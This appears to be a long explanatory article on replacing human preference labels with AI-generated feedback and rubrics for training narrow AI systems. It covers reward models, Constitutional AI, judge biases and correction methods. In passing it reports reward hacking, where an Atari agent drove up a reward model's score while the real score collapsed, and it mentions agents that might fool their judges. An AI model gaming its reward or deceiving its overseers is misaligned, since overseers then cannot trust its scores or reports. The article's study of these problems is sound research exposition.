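# AI-generated feedback as a cheap substitute for human labels on narrow tasks

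## Narrow systems, reward models and the cost of human feedback

Reinforcement learning methods train an AI system by trial and error. The system produces outputs, each output is scored, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Games have a built-in score, but most useful tasks do not, so developers have mostly paid people to judge the outputs. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) instead uses a language model to judge them, either by picking the better of two outputs or by checking one output against a list of criteria.

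Replacing human labels with AI feedback bears on a dispute about what kind of AI to build. Some safety researchers would rather have many narrow systems, each trained and used for one task or domain, than a single general agent, because people can test a narrow system more thoroughly and confine it more easily. A standing objection is that every narrow system needs its own feedback, which is expensive to collect from people. Cheap feedback from a language model would seem to answer this objection, but the judge may itself have to be a capable general model, in which case the narrow systems would still depend on a general one.

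### How human judgements train a system

Suppose a clinic wants a system that drafts replies to patients' written questions for a nurse to check and send. One patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A good draft has to be medically correct, ask about anything that would change the advice, such as kidney problems, and be clear enough for a worried person to follow. No program can compute how good a draft is, but an experienced nurse can usually tell by reading it.

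The model that writes the drafts is the *policy*. A policy maps a situation (here, the patient's question) to a probability distribution over actions (here, replies), so the same question can yield different drafts. A *preference label* records which of two drafts answering the same question a nurse judged better. The nurse could instead score each draft out of ten, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

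Training can run through far more drafts than any nurse could read. A second network, the *reward model*, therefore stands in for her. It takes a question and a draft and returns a single number. Developers fit it to the preference labels with a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer one draft to the other:

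$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of drafts A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Fitting adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the nurses made. Labellers also make mistakes, so Christiano's team used a version of the formula that assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

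Reinforcement learning can begin once the reward model is ready. The policy writes a draft (one such sample is a *rollout*), the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards higher-scoring drafts. Most recipes also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts far from the model it started as, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for drafts unlike those the nurses saw. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this pipeline as the standard one. RLHF is now used alongside a newer method for tasks where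 a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems, but the clinic has no such program.

### Where the money goes

The reward model was intended from the start to save on human feedback. Christiano and colleagues wrote that using human feedback directly as the reward would be prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, their contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. The contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, the 700 comparisons used for a simulated robot task take at most an hour. All the experiments with real human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

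Those figures understate what the method would require in a clinic. The contractors were not experts and had one or two sentences of instruction. A nurse comparing two drafts about a drug interaction needs much longer than five seconds, and her time is expensive. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes large, high-quality sets of preference labels as costly and slow to collect, even though each label is simple. Lambert likewise writes that RLHF requires much more compute, time and spending on data than plain fine-tuning on example answers.

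The clinic may also have to keep buying labels after the first batch. A reward model is an approximation, and a policy trained hard against it may find drafts that score well without being good, which is called *reward hacking*. In one Atari experiment, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Fresh labels on the policy's current drafts help to reduce this problem, but they make feedback an ongoing expense, and each narrow system would need its own labels.

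### Reward modelling as a safety proposal

The Atari result appears in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which turned this training method into a programme for safety. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted to build agents that behave as their users intend. Their main idea is to have the reward model learn what to achieve and the policy learn how to achieve it. A developer can then check the reward model against the user's judgements before testing whether the policy scores well on it, and can later switch to a stronger policy without relearning the objective.

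The programme rests on two assumptions: that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The drafting example fits the second assumption fairly well, because a nurse can spot a dangerous omission in a reply faster than she can write a good reply herself. It fits less well when the error is hard to see, such as a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph.

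Leike and colleagues argued that safe training should not raise costs or reduce performance, because either would give developers a reason to skip it. They listed the amount of feedback first among the obstacles and asked whether a reward model could become accurate enough with the labels a realistic budget allows. In a footnote, they estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours of material, would cost about $50 million at $10 an hour if annotation took ten times the films' running time.

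They also saw two ways to get more out of each hour of human time, both using other AI systems. An agent that has already learned broad real-world tasks may have picked up concepts close to what people want. If so, explaining a new objective to it would take far less feedback than teaching the objective from scratch. Agents trained on simpler, narrower tasks could also help a person evaluate harder ones. For instance, a user judging a machine-written novel might rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. The researchers called this second approach recursive reward modelling, and left open whether the assistants' mistakes would compound from one round to the next.

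### Hubinger's narrow version

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated the narrowness of non-recursive reward modeling as a safety feature. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a three-part proposal called "narrow reward modeling + transparency tools".

The developers choose one problem or domain and train a reward model and an agent on it together, with people judging the agent's behaviour throughout. They also train the agent to recognise when an input is too unlike its training data and halt. The clinic's system would draft an answer to a question about ibuprofen but halt at a message about a disputed bill. Finally, people use transparency tools to work out what both networks are computing, and use what they find in further training.

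Because the agent halts on inputs it treats as unfamiliar, the reward model has to be right only on the rest. The clinic, for example, need not worry about how the model would score legal advice. Hubinger was still unwilling to predict whether the scheme would produce the right objective, because the result depends too much on the quality of the feedback, how well the agent can detect unfamiliar inputs, and whether it can fool its judges.

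He also acknowledged that the inspection is weaker because the human overseer works without help from an AI model, which several of the other proposals he reviewed provide. He suggested checking that the agent is "myopic", meaning that it considers only the current step or episode, but noted that this might rule out domains whose rewards depend on the long run. An agent that drafts single replies would easily pass this check, but one that manages a patient's diabetes over a year would not.

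Hubinger judged every proposal on safety and on two kinds of competitiveness, a distinction he introduced in this paper. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the things people want advanced AI for. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. The clinic's drafting system, for example, might be cheap to train but useless to anyone who wanted a general assistant.

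He thought narrow reward modelling had a real advantage in training because it needs only feedback, which people can give more easily, and perhaps more reliably, than demonstrations of the task. He assumed that the feedback would come from humans. He also considered only a single system and did not estimate the cost of repeating the process across many domains. This omission matters because a narrow system covers one domain by design, and any serious alternative to a general agent would need a great many of them.

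His main worry about performance was the narrowness itself. How much it matters depends on whether truly general systems are feasible and whether the economy needs them, and he referred readers to Eric Drexler on that question.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that developers could mostly provide the services people want from AI, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, with many task-focused systems rather than one general agent. A separate and increasingly automated development process would create new services, so the services themselves would not need to be able to improve themselves. Drexler called this approach comprehensive AI services. He argued that it could match a general agent's capabilities while letting developers test components individually, compare independent systems and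 use some systems to check others. He did not claim that the approach was inherently safe, and he thought advanced services would make dangerous general agents easier to build.

Drexler counts a system as narrow if its task is narrow, even if its knowledge is broad. In his main example, a translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but still only translate. To help people specify each service's goals, he proposed broad predictive models of human approval, learned from news, fiction, law and other records of how people react to events. These models would give every new service a starting estimate of what its users want, and developers would ask people for advice where a model was unsure. Drexler thought such broad models were compatible with the case for services, because a model that predicts approval is not itself an agent with goals.

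### The argument against cheap feedback

A critic of narrow systems can accept that language models now supply feedback at low cost and still argue that this does not solve the problems with narrow systems. The argument has four premises, with an intermediate conclusion after the third.

1. Many narrow systems need many separate supplies of feedback, and with human labels that cost is prohibitive.
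2. AI feedback cuts the cost without an unacceptable loss of quality.
3. Feedback of that quality needs a capable general model.

So the narrow systems are affordable only by relying on a capable general model.

4. Such reliance removes much of the reason for building narrow systems.

If all four hold, AI feedback makes narrow systems affordable but also largely pointless. The argument covers only tasks without an automatic score, since a program can supply the reward for a narrow system that plays chess or proves theorems.

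Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. Premise 1 depends on how many labels a task needs, what each one costs, and how far labels for one task carry over to the next. Whether the cost is "prohibitive" also depends on who is paying, and a hospital chain and a two-person clinic will have different limits. To test premise 2, one would train the same policy on human and on AI feedback and compare the results, though an error rate that is acceptable in film recommendations could be unacceptable in advice about medicines. To test premise 3, one would compare different judges, since a small or specialised model might be good enough, as might a weak general model with help from a few experts.

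Someone defending narrow systems can dispute premise 1 by arguing that human labels are affordable, or premise 3 by arguing that a modest judge is enough. Refuting premise 2 would not help, because developers would still have to pay for human labels.

Premise 4 is only partly empirical, because it depends on what narrow systems are for. If the goal is that nobody builds a capable general model, needing one as a judge defeats that goal. If the goal is a deployed product that people can test and confine, using a general model only in training might be compatible with it, unless the judge's faults pass into the systems it scores. Experiments can measure whether that happens.

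## Preference labels written by a language model

With reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the clinic would follow the same procedure, except that a language model, the *judge*, would label the pairs of drafts in the nurse's place. Premise 2, that AI feedback saves money without an unacceptable loss of quality, therefore depends on how good the judge's labels are.

### From a prompt to a reward

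*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a paper from Google (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in detail. The developer writes a prompt that starts with instructions on what makes a good output, sometimes followed by a few solved examples. The prompt then gives the patient's question and the two drafts, numbered 1 and 2, and ends with an unfinished line such as "Preferred draft =". A language model continues a text by giving every possible next word a probability. The developer takes the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them so that they add up to 100%.

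Suppose draft A includes a question to the patient about kidney problems and draft B does not. When A is listed first, the judge assigns a probability of 54% to "1", 18% to "2", and the remaining 28% to other words. Rescaling the probabilities of "1" and "2" to sum to 100% gives A 75% and B 25%.

Part of that lead may come from A's place in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the outputs, their largest judge picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. In those pairs, the large model nearly always chose the first output, and the smaller ones chose the second. The remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and average the results. Suppose that with B first, the judge gives "1" 36% and "2" 44%, which rescales to 45% for B and 55% for A. The average for A is then (75% + 55%) / 2 = 65%. Being first added ten points to either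 draft's score, and averaging cancels that advantage.

The finished label is 65% for A and 35% for B. Developers call this a *soft* label, as opposed to a *hard* label that simply records A as the winner. The reward model trains on it with the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section, by minimising

$$-0.65\,\log P(A \succ B) \;-\; 0.35\,\log P(B \succ A)$$

For this pair alone, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points. A hard label would keep pushing the two scores apart without limit, as if the judge had been certain. Lee and colleagues point out that training the reward model this way is a form of distillation, because a small network learns to reproduce a larger model's preferences. Once the reward model can score any draft, reinforcement learning proceeds exactly as it does with human labels.

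They also tried a shortcut, direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model. During reinforcement learning the judge reads each rollout on its own and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward is the expected rating:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i)$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 10% to a rating of 6, 30% to 7, 40% to 8 and 20% to 9, the expected rating is 0.6 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.7. The developer then rescales it to run from −1 to 1, which gives about 0.49 if the rescaling is linear. Two drafts whose most likely rating is 8 can still receive different rewards, so the policy can learn from small improvements. A draft's position cannot affect its rating because the prompt contains only one draft. The direct variant also has no reward model to go out of date as the policy's drafts change, but the judge has to run on every rollout.

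### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began at the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmful outputs. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". A model first criticised and revised its own replies using these principles, and the team fine-tuned it on the revisions. In the second stage, a judge model compared pairs of replies. Each comparison used one of 16 principles drawn at random, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give.

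The method still used many human labels. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They noted that they could have mixed both kinds of label for both goals, but kept them apart to show what the AI labels could do alone.

They also found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But when the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it gave the reply it had argued for a probability close to 100%, which made the labels nearly hard. They got their best results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

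Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. The workers who supplied those labels were asked only to choose the more harmless reply, and they often chose evasive refusals. The workers who judged the finished assistants had new instructions to prefer a reply that explained its objection over one that dodged the question, so the assistant trained on human labels was marked down for evasiveness that its labellers had often rewarded.

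A developer who changes her mind about what she wants can rewrite a principle and have the model relabel the data, whereas with human labels she has to collect a new batch. For example, a clinic that decides its drafts should always name a pharmacist to call could relabel its old pairs overnight. Bai and colleagues had listed this advantage among their aims.

### Three tests of a substitute

Whether AI labels can "substitute" for human ones is really three questions, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

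*Agreement* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same output as a person. Measuring it requires only a batch of pairs with human labels and no training.

The *policy quality* comparison, required for premise 2, compares a policy trained on human labels with one trained on AI labels. Everything else stays the same, and the evaluators do not know which policy produced each output.

*Robustness* is whether the policy trained on AI labels performs as well as the one trained on human labels when training optimizes the reward more strongly, when questions differ from those in the training set, or when a rare mistake would be serious. An AI judge could agree with nurses on 95% of pairs and still be wrong on most of those involving kidney disease. Average ratings of the finished system would barely reflect the problem.

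### Lee and colleagues' comparison

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels, which Constitutional AI had not done because its reward model mixed human and AI labels. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. The human labels came from existing public datasets, with about 92,000 comparisons for summaries and more than 40,000 for each dialogue task. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model from 2023, produced new labels for the same kind of pairs. The team trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy against each reward model, starting from the same baseline, a small PaLM 2 model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Human evaluators then judged the outputs.

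| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback | AI-feedback policy preferred head to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred over the baseline | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred over the baseline | 63% | 64% | 52% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% | not measured |

The differences on the first two tasks could be due to chance, but AI feedback's advantage on harmlessness, where the baseline scored 64%, is statistically significant. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

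Length accounts for part of the improvement over the baseline. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries, averaging 164 and 161 characters against the baseline's 132, and people tend to favour longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the policies beat the baseline 59% and 61% of the time. The two kinds of feedback still performed about equally well, but the gain from either was much smaller than before the correction. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind produced a meaningful improvement after the same correction, so their similar results there are little evidence that AI feedback can replace human labels.

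On summaries, the large, small and extra-small versions of PaLM 2 agreed with human labels 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7% of the time. Earlier research had put human agreement on that dataset at 73–77%, so the large model looks about as good as another person. This comparison probably overstates its performance, because Lee and colleagues measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. On the dialogue tasks, their best prompts produced 69% agreement for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

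The most surprising result came from the extra-small judge, whose labels agreed with people's only 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Evaluators still preferred summaries from the policy trained on those labels to the baseline's 68% of the time. The figure for the large judge's policy was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant. After the length correction, both policies were preferred 59% of the time. The direct variant, with an extra-small judge, did at least as well, with a preference rate of 74% before correction and 65% after.

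Averaging over both orders may explain how such poor labels could work, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. The extra-small judge chose by position in more than half of all pairs. In many of those pairs, its two choices would roughly cancel, leaving a soft label near 50% that has little effect on the reward model. The labels with more effect would tend to come from pairs where the judge had responded to the text.

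In another experiment too, agreement with human preferences did not reliably indicate policy quality. Lee and colleagues compared a short prompt with a detailed one that also asked the judge to reason first. The detailed prompt raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. But the reward model trained on its labels was less accurate at predicting held-out human preferences, at 74.2% against 77.9%. A developer who chose between the prompts by testing the reward models would have picked the worse policy, and could have found this out only by training the policies and showing their outputs to people.

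The study provides little evidence about robustness. For each policy, the team shortlisted four checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) and chose the best by using another language model and looking at some examples. This is sensible for a developer, but it hides what happens when training runs too long.

### Newer evidence and specialist work

Lee and colleagues studied tasks where an ordinary reader can tell a good output from a bad one. They wrote that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard for preference labels in medicine, law and employment. Many of the narrow systems that people would most like to build are in those fields.

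No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with specialists, for example by having nurses label one copy of the dataset and a current model label the other. Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his textbook that no study has focused on the balance between human and AI feedback across broader domains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field, still cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback. Its only example from a specialist domain is a project that used GPT-4o to mark medical answers right or wrong.

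Industry practice offers indirect and mixed evidence. Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method and advises newcomers to try it first. He also reports that companies widely regard human data as a major technical advantage, and that larger operations are likely to add it eventually. Nvidia, for example, trained several recent models on both human preferences and language-model feedback. Companies would have little reason to keep paying for human labels if AI labels were as good for every purpose, though they may be paying partly out of caution.

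*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) used a newer judge to relabel votes from Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. The judge agreed with the visitors 68% of the time, which is no better than PaLM 2 did on dialogue in 2023. This does not show that judges have not improved, because individual votes are noisy and even a perfect judge could not match all of them. The figure is also weak evidence about specialist work, since only about 5.5% of Arena's votes concern what the site classes as expert questions.

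*TIGER* (2026) trained separate reward models on ratings of research ideas by two PhD researchers and three recent language models. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences about 9 percentage points better than the one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings did. The equivalent gap for Gemini 3.7 Flash was about 8 points. So capable judges differ consistently on this task, and a reward model learns the preferences of the judge whose ratings it was trained on. At least some of the language models' preferences must therefore differ from the researchers'.

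### Noise and bias

Consistent differences of this kind do more damage than random mistakes. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. *Noise* means errors in no particular direction, such as those that arise because nurses get tired, click the wrong button or have different tastes. *Bias* means errors that consistently go in the same direction, as when a judge favours longer drafts.

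A small calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that when two drafts are equally accurate, the clinic's nurses prefer the shorter one 60% of the time. The reward model has to learn this from labels. With *n* independent nurse labels, the typical error in the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

which comes to 4.9 percentage points for 100 labels and 0.5 points for 10,000. The noise averages out. Now suppose the judge leans towards longer drafts and picks the shorter one only 45% of the time. Its labels average out as well, but they settle on 45%. In general,

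$$(\text{typical error})^2 = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

and only the second term shrinks as labels accumulate. With 10,000 AI labels the typical error is still 15 points, about three times the error from 100 nurse labels. The clinic's reward model would learn to reward long drafts, and buying more AI labels would only entrench the mistake.

The same reasoning helps explain the extra-small judge. An agreement rate of 62.7% is harmless if most of the disagreements are random, but even a 90% rate can be harmful if the remaining disagreements all share the same bias. Because the agreement rate alone does not distinguish these cases, developers have to look at which pairs the judge gets wrong.

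Averaging over both orders removes position bias because the developer knows its form in advance and can reverse it. Swapping the order of two drafts does not correct other biases, which have no such simple remedy. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists two from earlier research: judges favour longer answers and the outputs of models similar to themselves.

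Lambert's rule describes a tendency, and the studies above contain exceptions. Anthropic's instructions biased its crowdworkers towards evasive replies, and Lee and colleagues' evaluators may have favoured long summaries. Bias also depends on whose judgement the system is supposed to follow. Crowdworkers with no medical training could be systematically wrong about drug interactions, and a good model judge might be less biased than they are if the standard is a nurse's judgement.

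### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

The simplest way to combine cheap, biased AI labels with expensive, noisy human labels is to pool them in one dataset. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries and found no gain. The policy trained on both kinds of label beat the baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels alone did so 74% of the time, a difference within chance. They suggested that other arrangements might work better, such as training on AI labels first and then refining the policy with human labels. Xia and colleagues argue that pooling does not, in general, correct a judge's bias and may even reinforce it. If 500 of the clinic's labels come from nurses and 10,000 come from a judge biased toward long drafts, the judge's bias will dominate the pooled data.

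Developers therefore tend to give human labels a special role. According to Lambert, people label the hardest pairs in some recent recipes, and a model labels the rest. Human labels can also serve as a filter. *RightDiff* (2026) used a large language model to write detailed comparisons of outputs from existing preference datasets, and discarded every comparison whose verdict contradicted the dataset's label. This filtering produces richer data from existing labels, but it cannot reduce the number of labels required because every pair needs a trusted one.

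Xia and colleagues' method does aim to reduce it. They start from direct preference optimisation, a technique that skips the reward model and adjusts the policy on preference pairs directly. As in any training, a loss function measures how badly the policy fits the labels. Their version computes the loss on all the AI labels and then subtracts an estimate of the error those labels introduce. The estimate comes from a small set of *n* pairs that have both kinds of label:

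$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a single pair. The bracket is zero when the judge and the nurse agree, and otherwise measures how far the AI label moves the policy away from the nurse's choice. The weight *w* corrects for differences between the two sets of drafts, for example if the nurses labelled drafts written by last year's model.

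In the clinic's length problem, for example, the judge chose the shorter draft in 45% of its 10,000 labels. On 500 further pairs that both the nurses and the judge labelled, the nurses chose the shorter draft 15 points more often. Adding the 15 points to the judge's 45% gives the right answer, 60%.

The savings depend on how often the judge and nurse disagree. If they disagree on 15% of pairs, and the judge chose the longer draft in all of them, the corrected estimate has a typical error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 nurse labels alone. Without the judge, the clinic would have needed about 860 nurse labels to match that precision. If they disagree on 25% of pairs, with the judge choosing the longer draft on 20% and the shorter on 5%, the correction still removes the bias, but the 10,000 AI labels make the estimate no more precise than the nurse labels alone.

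Xia and colleagues prove a more general result of the same kind. Up to constants, the reward that the policy loses by learning from imperfect labels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \text{a term for errors in the weights}$$

where *N* is the number of AI labels, *n* the number of human labels, *v* a measure of how flexible the policy is, and ν the rate at which judge and human disagree. More AI labels shrink only the first term. Cutting the second takes either more human labels or a judge that agrees with people more often.

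In their experiments, the correction clearly beat pooling. For summaries, they randomly flipped 40% of the human labels in a dataset to imitate a poor judge, then restored the true label on a fifth of the pairs. A policy trained on the pooled labels beat reference summaries 65% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained with the correction and 80% for one trained entirely on true labels. The results for dialogue were similar, at 55%, 67% and 68%. A second method, which does not assume the Bradley–Terry formula, also improved on pooling, but by a smaller margin than the first on summaries.

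These results are less encouraging for the clinic than they look, because random flips add noise, whereas the worry about AI labels is bias. A more realistic test used two real language models that agreed on 62% of pairs. The stronger model stood in for the human labeller and also graded the results. The correction again helped, raising the win rate from 72% to 79%, compared with 84% for a policy trained only on the stronger model's labels. None of these tests combined labels from real people with those from an actual AI judge. The comparisons also lacked a policy trained on only the human-labelled fifth of the data, so they do not show how much the AI labels added over using the human labels alone.

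*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion on the related problem of how to divide a fixed budget between true labels and cheaper human preferences over AI-generated outputs to estimate a statistical quantity. The proposed method outperforms spending the whole budget on true labels chosen without regard to the case, even when the predictions that guide it are wrong. But an estimate based on preferences alone is inconsistent, meaning that it may not approach the right answer no matter how many preferences are collected.

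A clinic that relies on AI labels therefore still needs some labels from its nurses. These would form a *gold set*, a small collection of trusted labels that developers use to check a judge. The clinic's gold set would have to cover replies to patients, because a model that judges translations or tenancy letters well may still misjudge medical advice. Every other narrow system would also need its own gold set, but it would be far smaller than the dataset it replaces if the judge and the experts mostly agree.

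## Scoring rubrics written by a language model

A preference label does not record why one draft is better than the other. If a judge prefers the longer draft, the developer cannot tell whether the judge preferred an extra warning in it or just its length. A *rubric* lists in advance what a good answer should contain, usually with a weight for each item, and the judge checks the draft against the list. Teachers have long graded essays this way, and since 2025 many researchers have used rubrics to compute the reward in reinforcement learning.

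Rubrics also split the expert's work into two jobs, listing what a good reply about ibuprofen contains and checking whether a particular draft contains it. The clinic could have its nurses write the list and a model do the checking, or have a model do both. For specialist tasks, premise 2 depends partly on how good model-written lists are.

### Labels, scores, tests and rubrics

Unlike a preference label, a rubric scores each draft on its own. The 1-to-10 rating in direct RLAIF does too, but it leaves the judge to decide what matters. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) class such a rating as "holistic" and treat it as a forerunner of rubrics. They use the word "rubric" mainly for two more detailed forms. An *analytic* rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as accuracy and tone, and an *atomic* rubric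 breaks the standard down into yes-or-no checks.

An automatic test is a program, so it gives the same verdict on the same draft every time, but a judge deciding whether a reply "asks about kidney problems" has to interpret language and can get it wrong. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

A single rubric can combine checks by a program with checks by a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. When a criterion concerned a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracted the value from the answer and a program compared it with the correct one. A judge scored the other criteria. If a program can check every criterion, this method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with an automatic test. The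 clinic could use a program to check that a reply is under 200 words, but would need a judge to check that it is clear.

### From criteria to a reward

The usual reward is the total weight of the criteria a draft satisfies, divided by the total weight of all of them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here *w* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c* is 1 if the draft meets it and 0 if not. The division keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so a question with twenty criteria does not count for more than a question with seven.

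Here is a possible rubric for the patient who asked about taking ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, with the judge's verdicts on two drafts.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and work against the tablets | 5 | yes | yes |
| Asks whether she has kidney problems | 4 | yes | no |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers | 3 | no | yes |
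| Names symptoms that need urgent attention | 2 | no | yes |
| Uses plain words | 1 | yes | yes |

The weights add up to 15. Draft A earns 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 points, for a reward of 0.67, and draft B earns 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11 points, for a reward of 0.73. Training would therefore favour draft B, which leaves out the question about her kidneys, because two less important items are together worth more points than that question.

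Yu and colleagues mark some criteria as essential and set the reward to zero if a draft fails any of them. If the first two criteria are essential, draft A keeps its 0.67 and draft B gets zero. The clinic could instead raise the weight on the kidney question, but it would then have to guess which combinations of less important criteria might still outweigh it.

Adding up points also discards information. A third draft that met only the first, third and fourth criteria would score 10 out of 15, the same as draft A, despite having different strengths. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model that estimates the draft's overall quality from the pattern of verdicts. A policy trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on average across four datasets than one trained on the usual sum. The gain is modest, and the sum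 remains a reasonable default.

The developer can instead show the judge the whole rubric, ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10, and rescale it to between 0 and 1. The judge can then treat a missing kidney question as worse than a missing list of symptoms without being told to. This method also needs only one call per draft, instead of a separate call for each criterion. But the developer can no longer see which criteria produced the rating, so a bad reward is harder to trace.

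Both versions usually feed an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples several drafts for the same question and compares each draft's reward with the group's average:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose four drafts score 0.73, 0.67, 0.40 and 0.20. Their average is 0.50, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all four had the same score, training on that question would not change the policy.

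Groups with identical scores are common when the reward is simply pass or fail. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, work through the arithmetic. If each draft passes with probability *p*, a group of *G* drafts all pass or all fail with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each draft has a 10% chance of passing, all eight drafts for a question will fail 43% of the time, and pass/fail scoring will give them all the same score. The policy therefore learns least from the questions it finds hardest. A rubric helps by giving partial credit for a near miss, although a plain 1-to-10 rating can do this too.

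### Writing the rubric and applying it

Either a clinician or a model can write a rubric, and either can apply it, which gives four combinations. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, rule out two on practical grounds. Having clinicians write and apply the rubrics gives the most valid scores but costs too much to repeat. If a model writes the rubrics and clinicians apply them, expert time goes to the less valuable job. In the two remaining combinations, a model applies the rubric, and either a clinician or a model writes it.

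One study compared rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics written by a language model. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases handled by Hyperscribe, a product that turns recordings of consultations into updates to a patient's chart. For each case, the clinician picked the best and worst of several notes the product had generated. The team accepted the clinician's rubric only if a model, applying it three times to each note, always scored the best note above the worst. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some of the failures may have been early drafts, but the pass rate suggests that even experts do not find it easy to put their judgement into a form a model can apply. The clinicians found treatment plans and patients' emotions among the hardest to capture.

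OpenAI's o3 model then wrote one rubric per case. Shah and colleagues used each rubric to rank ten notes per case and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. A value of 0.5 means two rankings put about three in four pairs of notes in the same order, ignoring ties. For the first four versions of the product, tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's and the model's. For the last three versions, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between clinician and model.

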